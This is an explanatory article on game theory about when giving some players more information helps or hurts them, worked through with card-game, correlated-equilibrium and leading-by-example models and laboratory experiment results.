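# Can giving some players more information make every player better off?

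## Why can knowing more hurt in a game when it never hurts a person deciding alone?

The value of information is how much learning something changes a person's expected payoff. In the early 1950s, statisticians worked out the theory for a single decision-maker and concluded that free information never makes that person worse off on average. This conclusion fails in games, where each player's payoff also depends on what other people decide. A player who learns something useful may end up worse off, and so may players who learned nothing. In other games, everyone gains even though only one player learned anything. This matters in practice when people act on uneven knowledge, such as drivers choosing a road or traders agreeing on a price.

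*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) introduced a card game that can be solved by hand. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) restates the version used by Bruno Bassan and co-authors. A dealer draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and Player 2 guesses after hearing it. If the guesses match, each player gets $2, whether they are right or wrong. If the guesses differ, the player who guessed correctly gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

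The colour of the card is the *state*, a fact that affects payoffs and that players may not know. A *signal* is what a player observes before acting. It may reveal the state fully (a look at the card), partly (a tip from someone who is right four times in five) or not at all. The *information structure* is the rule that fixes which signals each player receives in each state, such as "player 1 sees the card and player 2 does not". Unless stated otherwise, all players know this rule, so player 2 knows that player 1 has looked but not what player 1 saw.

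An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, given what each knows. When the state is uncertain, game theorists call it a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A player's *expected payoff* is their average payoff across both red and black cards, calculated before any signal arrives. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off, and it is strict when every player gains. For example, moving both players from $2 to $3 is a strict Pareto improvement, but moving them from $3 each to $1 for player 1 and $4 for player 2 is not a Pareto improvement, because player 1 loses.

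### One person, no opponents

Suppose there is no player 2, and the remaining guesser gets $6 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With no information, the guesser expects $3. A tip that is right 80% of the time raises this to $4.80, and a look at the card raises it to $6. A tip that is right only half the time doesn't help, but it doesn't hurt either, because the guesser can ignore it and still expect $3.

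The general result is due to the statistician David Blackwell. It needs an exact meaning for "more informative", which Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, set out as follows. Let π(s|k) be the probability that the first signal takes the value s when the state is k, and let π′(s′|k) be the same for the second signal. The first is more informative than the second if there is some random rule Q, which turns each value s into a value s′ with probability Q(s′|s), such that

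π′(s′|k) = Σₛ π(s|k) · Q(s′|s) for every state k and every value s′.

Adding noise to the first signal produces the second, which is called garbling. For example, if a tip is right 80% of the time and someone reverses it at random one time in three, the resulting tip is right 60% of the time. The rule Q may depend on the signal but not on the state, because whoever adds the noise does not know the state either.

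By Blackwell's theorem, one signal gives at least as high an expected payoff as another in every one-person decision problem if and only if it is more informative in this sense. The "if" direction has a short proof. A person with the better signal can privately add the noise to get a signal equivalent to the worse one, then follow any plan they would have followed with that. So they can still achieve anything the worse signal would have allowed. Ignoring a signal is the extreme case, in which the noise removes all its information.

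The other half, which is harder to prove, says that if garbling cannot turn the first signal into the second, the second does strictly better in some decision problem. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two possible states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved the general case for signals with finitely many values, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

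Many pairs of signals can't be ranked. If the state is the exact card drawn from a full deck, one signal might give its colour and another whether it is a picture card. Neither is a noisy copy of the other, and which one a gambler would prefer depends on the bet. Even when the theorem ranks two signals, it doesn't measure how much better one is than the other. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) measures this by the largest gain that extra information could bring a single decision-maker under any nonnegative payoffs. This bound is useful when the payoffs are less settled than the information.

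The guarantee has conditions. It applies to the average outcome expected before the signal arrives, so a good tip can still mislead in a particular case. It also assumes that the information is free, that the person draws the right conclusions from it and, most importantly, that nothing else changes when the person learns more. The card is red or black with the same probability whether or not anyone has looked at it, but an opponent may act differently if they know that the person has looked.

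### The card game in four versions

If nobody sees the card, player 1 is right half the time, whichever colour they guess. Player 2 can copy the guess for a sure $2, or name the other colour for an even chance of $6, which is worth $3 on average. Player 2 therefore names the other colour, so exactly one of them is right and each expects $3.

When only player 2 sees the card, naming the true colour is best for player 2 whatever player 1 has said. If player 1 guessed right, player 2 gets $2 by agreeing and nothing by disagreeing. If player 1 guessed wrong, player 2 gets $6 by disagreeing and only $2 by agreeing. Player 1 still guesses without seeing the card, so half the time both are right and get $2 each, and otherwise player 1 gets nothing and player 2 gets $6. On average, player 1 gets $1 and player 2 gets $4.

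If both see the card, player 2 again names the true colour. Player 1 foresees this and would get $2 for naming the true colour and nothing for lying, so both name the true colour and get $2 each.

In the remaining version, only player 1 sees the card. This changes how player 2 plays, even though player 2 has no more access to the card than before. If player 2 is going to copy, player 1 gets $2 whether they tell the truth or lie. If player 2 is going to disagree, player 1 gets $6 for the truth and nothing for a lie. Telling the truth is therefore never worse for player 1 and sometimes much better, and player 2 can work this out. If q is the probability player 2 assigns to player 1's guess being right, copying pays player 2 $2 and disagreeing pays 6(1 − q) dollars on average, so copying is better when q exceeds 2/3. A player 1 who hasn't seen the card is right with probability 1/2, so player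 2 does better by disagreeing. A player 1 who has seen it has every reason to name the true colour, and so is right with a probability at or near 1. Disagreeing would then almost certainly leave player 2 with nothing, so player 2 copies and both get $2.

Player 1 has lost a dollar by looking at the card, and would like to ignore what it showed. If player 1 promised to guess by tossing a coin and player 2 believed it, player 2 would disagree as before and each would expect $3. But player 1, who knows the colour, could then name it and collect $6 for certain instead of an average of $3 from the coin, so player 2 does not believe the promise. Lying occasionally doesn't help either. While player 2 copies, player 1 gains nothing by lying. If player 1 lied often enough to make player 2 disagree, player 1 would lose money on each lie and return to telling the truth. Every equilibrium of this version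 therefore ends with player 2 copying and each player getting $2.

| Who sees the card | How often the guesses match | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| Only player 1 | Always | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Only player 2 | Half the time | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| Both | Always | $2 | $2 | $4 |

The comparison between rows is unambiguous because each version of this game has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that many games have several equilibria, and that changing the signals alters all of them and sometimes their number. The size and even the direction of the effect then depend on which equilibrium before the change is compared with which equilibrium after it.

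The last column gives a different reason for caution. The two players collect $6 between them when their guesses differ and $4 when they match. With nobody informed, their guesses always differ, so no information could raise the total. The game proves that knowledge can do harm, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

A small extension shows that the harm need not grow steadily with the quality of the information. Suppose player 1 receives a tip that is right with probability a, somewhere between 1/2 and 1, and player 2 knows a but not the tip. Below a = 2/3, player 2 still prefers to disagree, so player 1 expects 6a dollars and player 2 expects 6(1 − a). At 60% accuracy that is $3.60 and $2.40, so player 1 gains from the tip and player 2 loses. Above 2/3, player 2 copies player 1 instead, and each gets $2. As the tip improves, player 1's payoff rises from $3 towards $4, then drops to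 $2. Player 1 would therefore rather have a 60% tip than a look at the card, even though the tip is a garbled version of the look and a lone guesser would always take the look.

### What the information changes

One effect of information, in games as in solitary decisions, is that actions fit the state better. When only player 2 sees the card, player 2 stops contradicting right guesses. This raises player 2's payoff from $0 to $2 in half of all rounds, which accounts for player 2's whole average gain of $1. It also lowers player 1's payoff by $4 in those rounds, which player 1 used to win outright, and so accounts for player 1's average loss of $2.

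Other players also react to what a player is known to know, as happened when player 1 alone saw the card. Bertschinger and colleagues describe a case from industry in which this hurts only the player who receives the information. Two firms make the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm, the follower, instead observes the other's output before choosing its own, the leader raises its output to 6. The follower's best response is 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. If the follower ignored what it saw and still made 4 units, it would earn only 8. The leader can work this out, so it would not believe a threat to ignore the observation. The follower learns an opponent's move instead of a state of nature, but the mechanism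 is the same as in the card game. Both losses depend on the other side knowing that the player is informed. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued from this that better information never hurts a player if the others are unaware of it.

Other people's reactions to information can hurt a player even when the players aren't rivals. In the classical model of social learning, people choose one after another, and each sees a private signal and the choices of those who went before. Nobody's payoff depends on anybody else's action. Yet *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) proves that private signals that are more informative in Blackwell's sense can leave some of these people worse off. Later people see what earlier ones chose but not what they knew, so changing everyone's private signals also changes how much later people can learn from the earlier choices.

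Finally, information can remove the uncertainty that a useful arrangement depends on. When neither card player has seen the card, they in effect share a $6 prize by lottery, and each accepts the lottery because neither knows who will win. Once both have seen the card, one of them would have to knowingly name the wrong colour and win nothing. Ignorance had made their cooperation credible, and the teaching site Game Theory 101 explains the general point. Similarly, two households cannot usefully insure each other against fire once both know whose house will burn.

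Bertschinger and colleagues proved that, if signals can be changed without restriction, almost every game has some small change to them that gives a player less information and a higher expected payoff. They also found conditions under which one such change helps all players at once. The theorem is weaker evidence about strategic harm than it first appears, because it measures information by a single number, such as mutual information (the average amount by which a signal shifts beliefs). Such a number ranks every pair of signals, including the many pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. Radner and Stiglitz had already objected that any such measure yields negative values of information even for a person deciding alone. For example, someone betting on a card's colour loses by swapping a signal about the colour for a longer message about the picture on the card.

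### Three comparisons

Whether information helps depends on what one sets it against, and claims about games often leave this open.

We can also compare informing nobody with informing only some of the players. In the card game, informing only player 1 costs both players $1, while informing only player 2 gains that player $1 and costs player 1 $2. Neither change is a Pareto improvement. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of other games in which information benefits all the players, only the one who receives it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody.

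The effect of informing both players instead of just one depends on which player already knows the card's colour. If player 1 has seen the card, showing it to player 2 as well changes nothing, because player 1's guess already reveals the colour. If player 2 has seen it, showing it to player 1 as well raises player 1's payoff from $1 to $2 and lowers player 2's from $4 to $2. Seeing the card therefore lowers player 1's payoff by $1 if player 2 hasn't seen it and raises it by $1 if player 2 has, so the value of this information to player 1 depends on what player 2 knows.

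*What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives an example that shows how far the two comparisons can diverge. The game is zero-sum, meaning player 2 pays whatever player 1 wins. Both players choose left or right at the same time. In state A, player 1 wins 1 only if both choose left, and in state B, player 1 wins 1 whenever the choices match. The two states are equally likely.

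- If nobody knows the state, player 1 expects 1/3. A match on the left always pays 1 and a match on the right pays 1/2 on average, and player 1 does best to choose left one time in three.
- If only player 1 knows it, player 1 can choose left in A and right in B. Whatever player 2 does, the choices then match in exactly one of the two states, and player 1 expects 1/2.
- If both know it, player 2 chooses right in state A and pays nothing. In state B player 1 wins half the time, so the average over the two states is 1/4.

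Compared with when neither player is informed, player 1 is better off if only player 1 is told, but worse off if the information is announced publicly. Evidence about public announcements is therefore a poor guide to the effects of private disclosure.

Comparing recipients means holding the amount of disclosure fixed and varying who gets it. In the card game, each player would rather be the one who looks. Player 1 gets $2 by looking and $1 if player 2 looks instead, while player 2 gets $4 by looking and $2 if player 1 does. Kamien and colleagues studied the position of an outsider, whom they call a maven, who has the information, doesn't play and can influence the outcome by choosing what to pass on. Suppose a maven in the card game can sell either a private look to player 2 or a promise of silence. Player 2 would pay up to $1 for the look and player 1 would pay up to $2 for the silence,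 so the maven earns more by telling nobody.

### Learning the state and learning that an option exists

In everyday speech, "information" covers both learning a state, as when a driver hears that a bridge is open this morning, and gaining an option, as when she hears for the first time that the bridge exists. Neither can hurt a person deciding alone, because she can disregard the report or decline to use the new road.

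Seeing the card and learning of the bridge are formally connected, because both add to what a player can do. If player 1 can't see the card, there are two possible plans, to say red or to say black. If player 1 can see it, there are four: always say red, always say black, say the true colour, or say the false one. Bertschinger and colleagues credit Olivier Gossner with treating knowledge in games this way. The two cases differ in what the player believed beforehand. A player who has not seen the card gives each colour a probability of one half, and the expected payoff averages over the two. A player who has never heard of the bridge gives it no probability, so any average taken in advance leaves it out. We therefore have to compare how people play before and after the discovery.

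*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers a player who splits one coarse action into finer versions and learns what each is worth, so that a player with two actions now has three. In the two-player zero-sum games that the paper analyses, this raises the player's expected payoff in equilibrium. If the finer versions need not keep the players' interests strictly opposed, the player may also find an option that both prefer. But in general, new options can hurt players just as new facts can. Suppose two firms each earn 3 from the only method they know, and both discover a second method. A firm that uses it alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 1, and if both use it they earn 2 each. Each firm does better with the new method whatever the other does, so both adopt it and each earns 1 less than before the discovery.

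## Can informing only some players raise every player's payoff?

Yes, and players who learn nothing can gain too. This can happen when players who need to coordinate learn a secret that is withheld from a player who would exploit it. It can also happen when the informed player moves first and that player's choice reveals only part of the information to the others. It cannot happen in the card game, because the two players already get the largest possible combined payoff when neither has seen the card.

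### A coin that two players see and a third does not

In the original example, published by the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1974, two people toss a coin out of a third person's sight, and all three gain. Kôno (2009), in *Noncooperative Game in Cooperation*, reproduces Aumann's payoffs. The payoffs below are different and seem to come from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's textbook *Game Theory* (1991). This version makes the point more clearly because it has only one equilibrium without the coin, while Aumann's has several.

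Player 1 picks U or D, player 2 picks L or R, and player 3 picks A, B or C, all at the same time. Each cell gives the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Players 1 and 2 pick | Player 3 picks A | Player 3 picks B | Player 3 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and L | 0, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| U and R | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D and L | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| D and R | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 3 |

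If player 3 picks A or C, player 1 gets 1 more from D than from U, whatever player 2 does. If player 3 picks B, player 1 gets the same from D as from U when player 2 picks L, and 2 more from D when player 2 picks R. Player 1 will therefore pick U only when certain that the others will pick L and B. By the same reasoning, player 2 will pick R only when certain that the others will pick D and B.

If player 1 picks U some of the time, player 2 must pick L every time. Against L, player 3 gets more from A than from B (3 instead of 2 after U, and 1 instead of 0 after D), so player 3 does not pick B, and U is not optimal for player 1. If player 2 picks R some of the time, player 1 must pick D every time. Player 3 then does better with C than with B, so R is not optimal for player 2. That leaves D, L and A, which is an equilibrium and gives everyone a payoff of 1. There is no other equilibrium, even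 if players randomise.

Now suppose players 1 and 2 see the result of a coin flip that player 3 cannot see. They play U and L on heads, and D and R on tails. The coin doesn't affect anyone's payoffs, and player 3 knows the plan but not how the coin landed. Picking A gives player 3 a payoff of 3 on heads and 0 on tails, for an average of 1.5. Picking C gives 0 on heads and 3 on tails, for the same average. Picking B gives 2 either way, so player 3 picks B and everyone gets 2. Players 1 and 2 have no reason to deviate, since neither can get more than 2 anywhere in the table. All three payoffs are double what they were when nobody saw the coin.

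The plan fails if player 3 also sees the coin. Player 3 would play A on heads and C on tails, hoping for 3 each time. On heads, player 1 would then get nothing from U and would switch to D. On tails, player 2 would get nothing from R and would switch to L. When all three players know how the coin landed, they play the original game in either case, and its only equilibrium gives each player 1. Informing players 1 and 2 therefore raises every player's payoff from 1 to 2, but informing player 3 as well returns it to 1.

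Of the eight possible groups of players who could see the coin, from nobody to all three, only the group of players 1 and 2 helps. Those two need to see it because their actions must match, and player 3 must not see it because player 3 would take advantage of knowing those actions. If only one player sees the coin, it just gives that player a way to randomise, which every player could already do. If player 3 and only one of the others see it, D, L and A is still the only equilibrium.

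Some of the incentives to follow the coin are only weak. On heads, player 1 would also get 2 from D, and on tails, player 2 would also get 2 from L. If player 3 picked A or C by mistake once in a thousand rounds, player 1 would do slightly better to play D on heads, and the plan would start to break down. But these ties come from using round numbers for the payoffs. If player 1 got 2.1 instead of 2 when the choices are U, L and B, and player 2 got 2.1 instead of 2 when they are D, R and B, following the coin would be strictly best for everyone. Without the coin, D, L and A would still be the only equilibrium.

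The old equilibrium still exists after the coin is introduced. If each player expects the others to ignore the coin, ignoring it is the best response, and everyone gets 1 as before. The coin makes a better outcome possible, but to reach it the players must expect one another to play the new equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibrium

The coin plan is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players act on linked private signals, even if those signals carry no information about payoffs. In the usual description, given in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their own action in it. In the coin game, the mediator would recommend U and L half the time, D and R the other half, and B to player 3 every time.

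Let p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that the mediator draws action aᵢ for player i and actions a₋ᵢ for the others, and let uᵢ be player i's payoff. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. In words, a player who hears a recommendation, and works out what it implies about the recommendations to others, does best by taking it. Each of these inequalities is an *obedience constraint*. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain that the mediator loses nothing by sending recommendations instead of some more elaborate signal. Whatever the players could achieve with any set of linked signals about irrelevant events, they could also achieve with recommendations that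 satisfy these constraints. The extension to states that do affect payoffs is called a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

Aumann also gave a two-person game in which both players gain from knowing part of a secret. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
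| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without signals, this game has three equilibria. In one, the players choose centre and middle and get 4 each. In the best one, player 1 chooses top with probability 2/3 and bottom otherwise, player 2 does the same with left and right, and each expects 14/3, or about 4.67. In the third, each player gets 56/23, or about 2.43.

Aumann's device draws A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it drew A, and player 2 learns only whether it drew C. Player 1 plays bottom after A and top otherwise, and player 2 plays right after C and left otherwise. Players 1 and 2 get 7 and 2 after A, 6 and 6 after B, and 2 and 7 after C, so each player's expected payoff is 5.

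This is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by departing from the plan. If the draw was A, player 1 knows that player 2 will play left, so bottom gives player 1 a payoff of 7, compared with 6 for top. If the draw was not A, it was equally likely to be B or C, so player 2 is equally likely to play left or right. Player 1's average payoff is then 4 from top, 3.5 from bottom and 1.5 from centre. Player 1 therefore does best to follow the plan in both cases, and since the game is symmetric, so does player 2.

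The payoff of 5 depends on what the players don't know. If player 1 knew that the draw was B, player 1 would expect player 2 to play left and would switch from top to bottom, to get 7 instead of 6. If the draw was A and player 2 knew that player 1 was about to play bottom, player 2 would switch from left to middle, to get 3 instead of 2. If both saw the draw, they could only use it to choose among the three equilibria they already had, and their average payoff could not exceed 14/3.

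This is a general difference between public and private signals of this kind. Kôno uses a simpler game from Fudenberg and Tirole, in which top-left pays the two players 5 and 1, top-right pays them nothing, bottom-left pays them 4 each, and bottom-right pays them 1 and 5. If both players see the same coin toss, they can use it to choose between the two unequal equilibria, top-left and bottom-right, for an average of 3 each. With private signals, they can also sometimes play bottom-left, so that each of the three outcomes happens a third of the time and each player expects 3.33. Again, a player is sometimes indifferent between following the signal and deviating.

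Linked signals can also lower both players' payoffs. Kôno removes the middle row and column from Aumann's game and finds all the equilibria that are possible with the same device. In one of them, player 1 always plays top after A and plays top one time in three after any other draw. Player 2 always plays left after C and plays left one time in three after any other draw. Each player then expects 38/9, or about 4.22, which is less than the 14/3, or about 4.67, they could have had by ignoring the device. This is the same device that gave each player 5, so knowing who received which signals is not enough to tell whether the players gained.

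In some games, private coordination cannot help. Forges and Ray note that Aumann had already ruled it out for two-person zero-sum games. When firms compete by choosing output, with constant unit costs and a price that falls linearly with total output, their only correlated equilibrium is the one they reach without signals. Private signals therefore could not have improved on the 16 that each firm earned in the output game described earlier.

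If players would disobey a recommendation after hearing it, having them commit beforehand sometimes helps. Forges and Ray give an example from Moulin and Vial in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. Both could do better by handing their decision to a device that picks one of three outcomes at random, giving them 3 and 3, 7 and 2, or 2 and 7, for an average of 4 each. A player who stays out while the other signs up can get at most 8/3, so both are willing to sign. But if they could hear the recommendation first and ignore it, the player due to receive 2 could sometimes get 4 by disobeying. Players can therefore get the extra payoff only by giving up their choice before they know the recommendation. Unlike the coin game, this requires an enforceable contract.

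### Leading by example

The signals discussed so far carry information only about each other. In most practical cases, the informed players know something that affects payoffs, and the others must decide whether to trust what they do with it. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can persuade followers who are free to ignore her and who know that she gains from their effort and so has an incentive to mislead them. As *Leading the Ignorant* summarises the model, she can lead by example, visibly working harder when the project is worth more.

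Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, reduce the idea to a game between a leader and a follower. Each has 1, and either keeps it or gives it to a common fund. Every gift pays both of them m, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5. If xᵢ is 1 when person i gives and 0 when person i keeps, and X is the number of gifts, person i ends up with

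1 − xᵢ + m·X.

A gift of 1 returns m to each of the two players, so a self-interested player who knows m gives only when m exceeds 1. But the pair receives 2m in total, so it gains whenever m exceeds 1/2. When m is 0.75, each player would have 1.5 if both gave and 1 if neither did, but a player who kept their 1 while the other gave would have 1.75.

| Who knows m | m = 0 | m = 0.75 | m = 1.5 | Leader expects | Follower expects |
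|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Neither gives | Neither gives | Neither gives | 1 | 1 |
| Both | Neither gives | Neither gives | Both give | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Leader only, gift hidden | Neither gives | Neither gives | Leader gives | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Leader only, gift visible | Neither gives | Both give | Both give | 1.83 | 1.83 |

If nobody knows m, a gift returns 0.75 on average, so neither player gives and each keeps 1. If both know m, both give when it is 1.5 and get 3 each, which makes their average payoff (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or 1.67. If only the leader knows m and the two choose without seeing each other's decision, the leader gives when m is 1.5 and the follower never gives. When m is 1.5, the leader therefore ends with 1.5 and the follower, who kept 1 and received 1.5, ends with 2.5. This is still a strict Pareto improvement over nobody knowing m, and the uninformed follower gains more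 than the leader.

If the follower sees the leader's decision before making his own, both give whenever m is 0.75 or 1.5. Each then expects a payoff of (1 + 1.5 + 3)/3, or 1.83, and no pattern of giving could produce a higher total. So both players do better when only one is informed than when neither or both are.

The follower can trust the leader's gift because she would not give to a worthless fund, where she would end with 0 even if he copied her. She gives when the fund pays 0.75 or 1.5, because she then gets 1.5 or 3 if he copies her, compared with 1 if neither gives. A follower who sees a gift can therefore rule out 0 and treats 0.75 and 1.5 as equally likely. His own gift then returns 1.125 on average and costs him 1, so he gives. If he sees no gift, he concludes that the fund is worthless and keeps his money.

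A spoken recommendation would be less reliable than giving first. Suppose the lowest return were 0.1 instead of 0. Even in the worst case, the leader would gain 0.1 by talking the follower into giving, so she would praise the fund whatever she knew, and the follower would learn nothing from her praise. If she has to give first, she still holds back in the worst case, because giving and being copied would leave her with only 0.2.

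The follower's ignorance is just as important as the leader's sacrifice. If he knew that m was 0.75, he would keep his money and still benefit from her gift, for a total of 1.75 instead of 1.5. She would foresee this and keep hers too. Because he can't tell this case from the better one, he gives his money in both cases. Each player therefore gains 0.5 in one case out of three compared with informing both, which raises the average payoff from 1.67 to 1.83. Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007), in *Leadership and Information*, found the same pattern in a model of an organisation without contracts, where a leader with exclusive information can bring about the best possible outcome for the group, provided that her actions reveal only part of what she knows.

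This depends on how often m is 1.5. If a share s of the leader's gifts come in that case, the follower's own gift returns 0.75 + 0.75s on average, which exceeds 1 only if s is more than a third. If middling projects were more than twice as common as excellent ones, copying every gift would lose him money. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) state the general condition for two people in *After you*. The average of m must be below 1, so that an uninformed person would not give unprompted, but the average of the values of m above 1/2 must exceed 1.

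It also depends on the leader having only two choices. Potters and colleagues point out that in Hermalin's model, followers can infer the exact return from the leader's action, so they end up knowing as much as she does. They still do better than if they knew nothing. But a leader who can choose any level of effort has to work harder than she would if followers already knew the return, to distinguish her project from a slightly worse one. The extra work benefits followers at her expense, so she would prefer that everyone be informed from the start. In the fund game, the leader gives 1 whether m is 0.75 or 1.5, so the follower can't tell which it is, and both players benefit from the follower's partial ignorance.

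In the model in *Leadership based on asymmetric information* (Komai and Stegeman, 2010), a leader is more likely to lack credibility in a large organisation, and followers then ignore her, with very inefficient results. In the fund game, a larger group can make the leader's example less informative because she has more reason to set one. Suppose there is a fourth possible return of 0.3, as likely as the others. With one follower, a leader who sees 0.3 keeps her money, since a gift that he copied would leave her with 0.6. With three followers, a gift that all of them copied would leave her with 1.2, so she gives. A gift now means that the return m is 0.3, 0.75 or 1.5, with an average of 0.85, so followers who always copied her would lose by it.

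Komai and Stegeman find that appointing several leaders, or a leader for whom acting is expensive, can restore credibility. The second remedy works here too. If giving cost the leader 2 instead of 1, she would give at 0.75 and 1.5 but not at 0.3, so her gift would again be worth copying.

### What people did in experiments

Potters and colleagues tested the two-person game in 2007 with 192 students at the University of Nottingham, using the same parameters. Keeping earned a player 40 pence, and giving paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence. Each student was either a leader or a follower for all 18 rounds, with a new random draw of anonymous partners each round. The leader always knew how much giving would pay. The researchers varied whether the follower also knew this and whether the follower saw the leader's decision before choosing. Each of the four versions had four sessions of 12 people.

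Players mostly behaved as predicted when the return was 0 or 60 pence, except that uninformed followers often made mistakes. The interesting differences were at 30 pence, where the pair gains from giving but each person would rather not give.

| When a gift paid 30 pence to each player | Leaders who gave | Followers who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Follower uninformed, gift hidden | 15% | 29% |
| Follower uninformed, gift visible | 75% | 64% |
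| Follower informed, gift hidden | 16% | 27% |
| Follower informed, gift visible | 27% | 9% |

Across all returns, uninformed followers copied 81% of the gifts they saw and 92% of the decisions to keep, which made leading by example worthwhile. At 30 pence, giving costs the leader a net 10 pence and a copied gift brings her 30, so she profits if giving raises the follower's chance of giving by at least 33 percentage points. It raised that chance by 73 points. Followers gained less from copying. After a gift, those who gave averaged 91.0 pence and those who kept averaged 85.9.

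With uninformed followers, making the gift visible raised the number of gifts by about half, from 77 to 117 a session. Average earnings for the whole session rose from £10.10 to £11.70 for leaders and from £10.40 to £12.30 for followers. The theory had predicted a rise from £8.40 to £13.20 for leaders and from £10.70 to £13.20 for followers. The gains were smaller than predicted partly because followers who could not see the gift gave about a third of the time anyway, which cost them money and helped the leaders. Still, both leaders and followers earned more in each of the four sessions with visible gifts than in any of the four with hidden gifts.

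There is weaker evidence that both players do better when only the leader is informed than when both are. When gifts were visible, players made 117 gifts a session if followers were uninformed and 81 if they were informed. Earnings differed in the predicted direction, but chance could easily have produced the difference. This is partly because an extra gift adds 20 pence to the pair's total when the return is 30 pence, while a missing gift takes away 80 pence when the return is 60 pence. Uninformed followers failed to copy about a fifth of gifts, and each failure at the 60 pence return cancelled the gain from four extra gifts at the 30 pence return. Players in pairs with an uninformed follower earned about £12.00 each, compared with the £11.90 or so that fully informed players would have earned by following the theory exactly.

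The experiment did not test the case where nobody knew the return. The theory predicts that everyone would then keep their money, which would have earned each player £7.20. The benefit of informing one player instead of none therefore depends on that prediction, although the gap in earnings is large.

Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, concludes from these results that a leader can sometimes be more effective by telling followers less. Weber notes that uninformed followers copied 81% of gifts, while informed followers copied only a third. The figure of a third applies to rounds with the middle return. When the return was high, informed followers almost always gave without needing an example. Keeping followers uninformed can help only if middle returns are common enough and followers trust the leader enough when the return is high.

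Followers might also copy a gift because they want to repay it. The versions with informed followers separate this motive from learning, because those followers have nothing to learn from a gift. Some people did reciprocate. At the middle return, informed followers gave after a third of gifts and never after a leader had kept her money. But because most leaders kept their money, seeing the leader's choice made followers less generous overall, and total earnings did not change significantly. Potters and colleagues concluded that information explained most of the effect in their game.

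Meidinger and Villeval reached the opposite conclusion in *Leadership in Teams*, finding that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through the information it revealed. Potters and colleagues attribute the difference to the game. Theirs has a single equilibrium, which is efficient and pays both players equally. Meidinger and Villeval's has several equilibria, none of which is efficient or pays players equally, and its players interact with the same people more often. Real organisations often resemble the more complicated game. Yu and Kocher (2020) later reviewed public goods experiments in which a first mover can set an example but cannot punish. Many studies reported higher contributions, but several reported weak or insignificant effects, so a good example is evidently not enough on its own to make everyone better off.

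In the 2005 experiment, Potters and colleagues also let 48 other students choose whether to reveal the leader's decision. (The versions with uninformed followers are the same in the 2005 and 2007 experiments.) Both players voted at the start of each round, before the leader learned the return, and the follower saw the leader's decision only if both agreed to reveal it. They agreed in 81% of cases. When they did, the average payoff per round was 67 pence for leaders and 71 pence for followers, compared with 53 and 54 pence when they did not. Some of this gap may reflect the kind of people who did not agree, since leaders who moved in secret after a failed vote were less generous than leaders whom the researchers had assigned to move in secret.

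Nearly all the disagreements arose because the leader, who was the informed player, voted for secrecy. Followers voted to see the leader's decision 99% of the time, and leaders voted to show it 82% of the time. Potters and colleagues suggest that people are used to benefiting from seeing what others do while hiding what they do themselves. Followers had copied 79% of the earlier gifts from leaders who voted for secrecy in the later rounds, compared with 87% for the other leaders. Even at 79%, the leaders who voted for secrecy would have earned more by letting the follower see their decision.

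## In which games is more information guaranteed to hurt nobody?

More information hurts nobody if the players, once they have it, all prefer the same achievable outcome. A team whose members receive identical payoffs always meets this condition, so informing only one member is safe too. In a zero-sum game, information can't hurt the player who receives it, but any gain is an equal loss for the opponent.

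### One outcome that is best for everyone

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001) proved the main theorem in *Positive value of information in games*. Suppose that, in a game with information structure S, the players can reach a combination of expected payoffs, u, that gives each of them at least as much as any other combination they could reach with any strategies, whether or not those strategies form an equilibrium. Then u is an equilibrium payoff under S, and no equilibrium under a coarser structure, in which players know the same or less, gives any player more.

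Players can ignore what they know, so with more information they can still reach every combination of payoffs that they could reach with less. Since u is at least as good for everyone as any combination they can reach with more information, it is also at least as good as any they can reach with less. The strategies that produce u are an equilibrium, because a player who gained by changing only their own strategy would reach a combination that gives them more than u does, and no such combination exists. A person deciding alone always has a highest achievable payoff, so the result that more information cannot hurt a single decision-maker is a special case.

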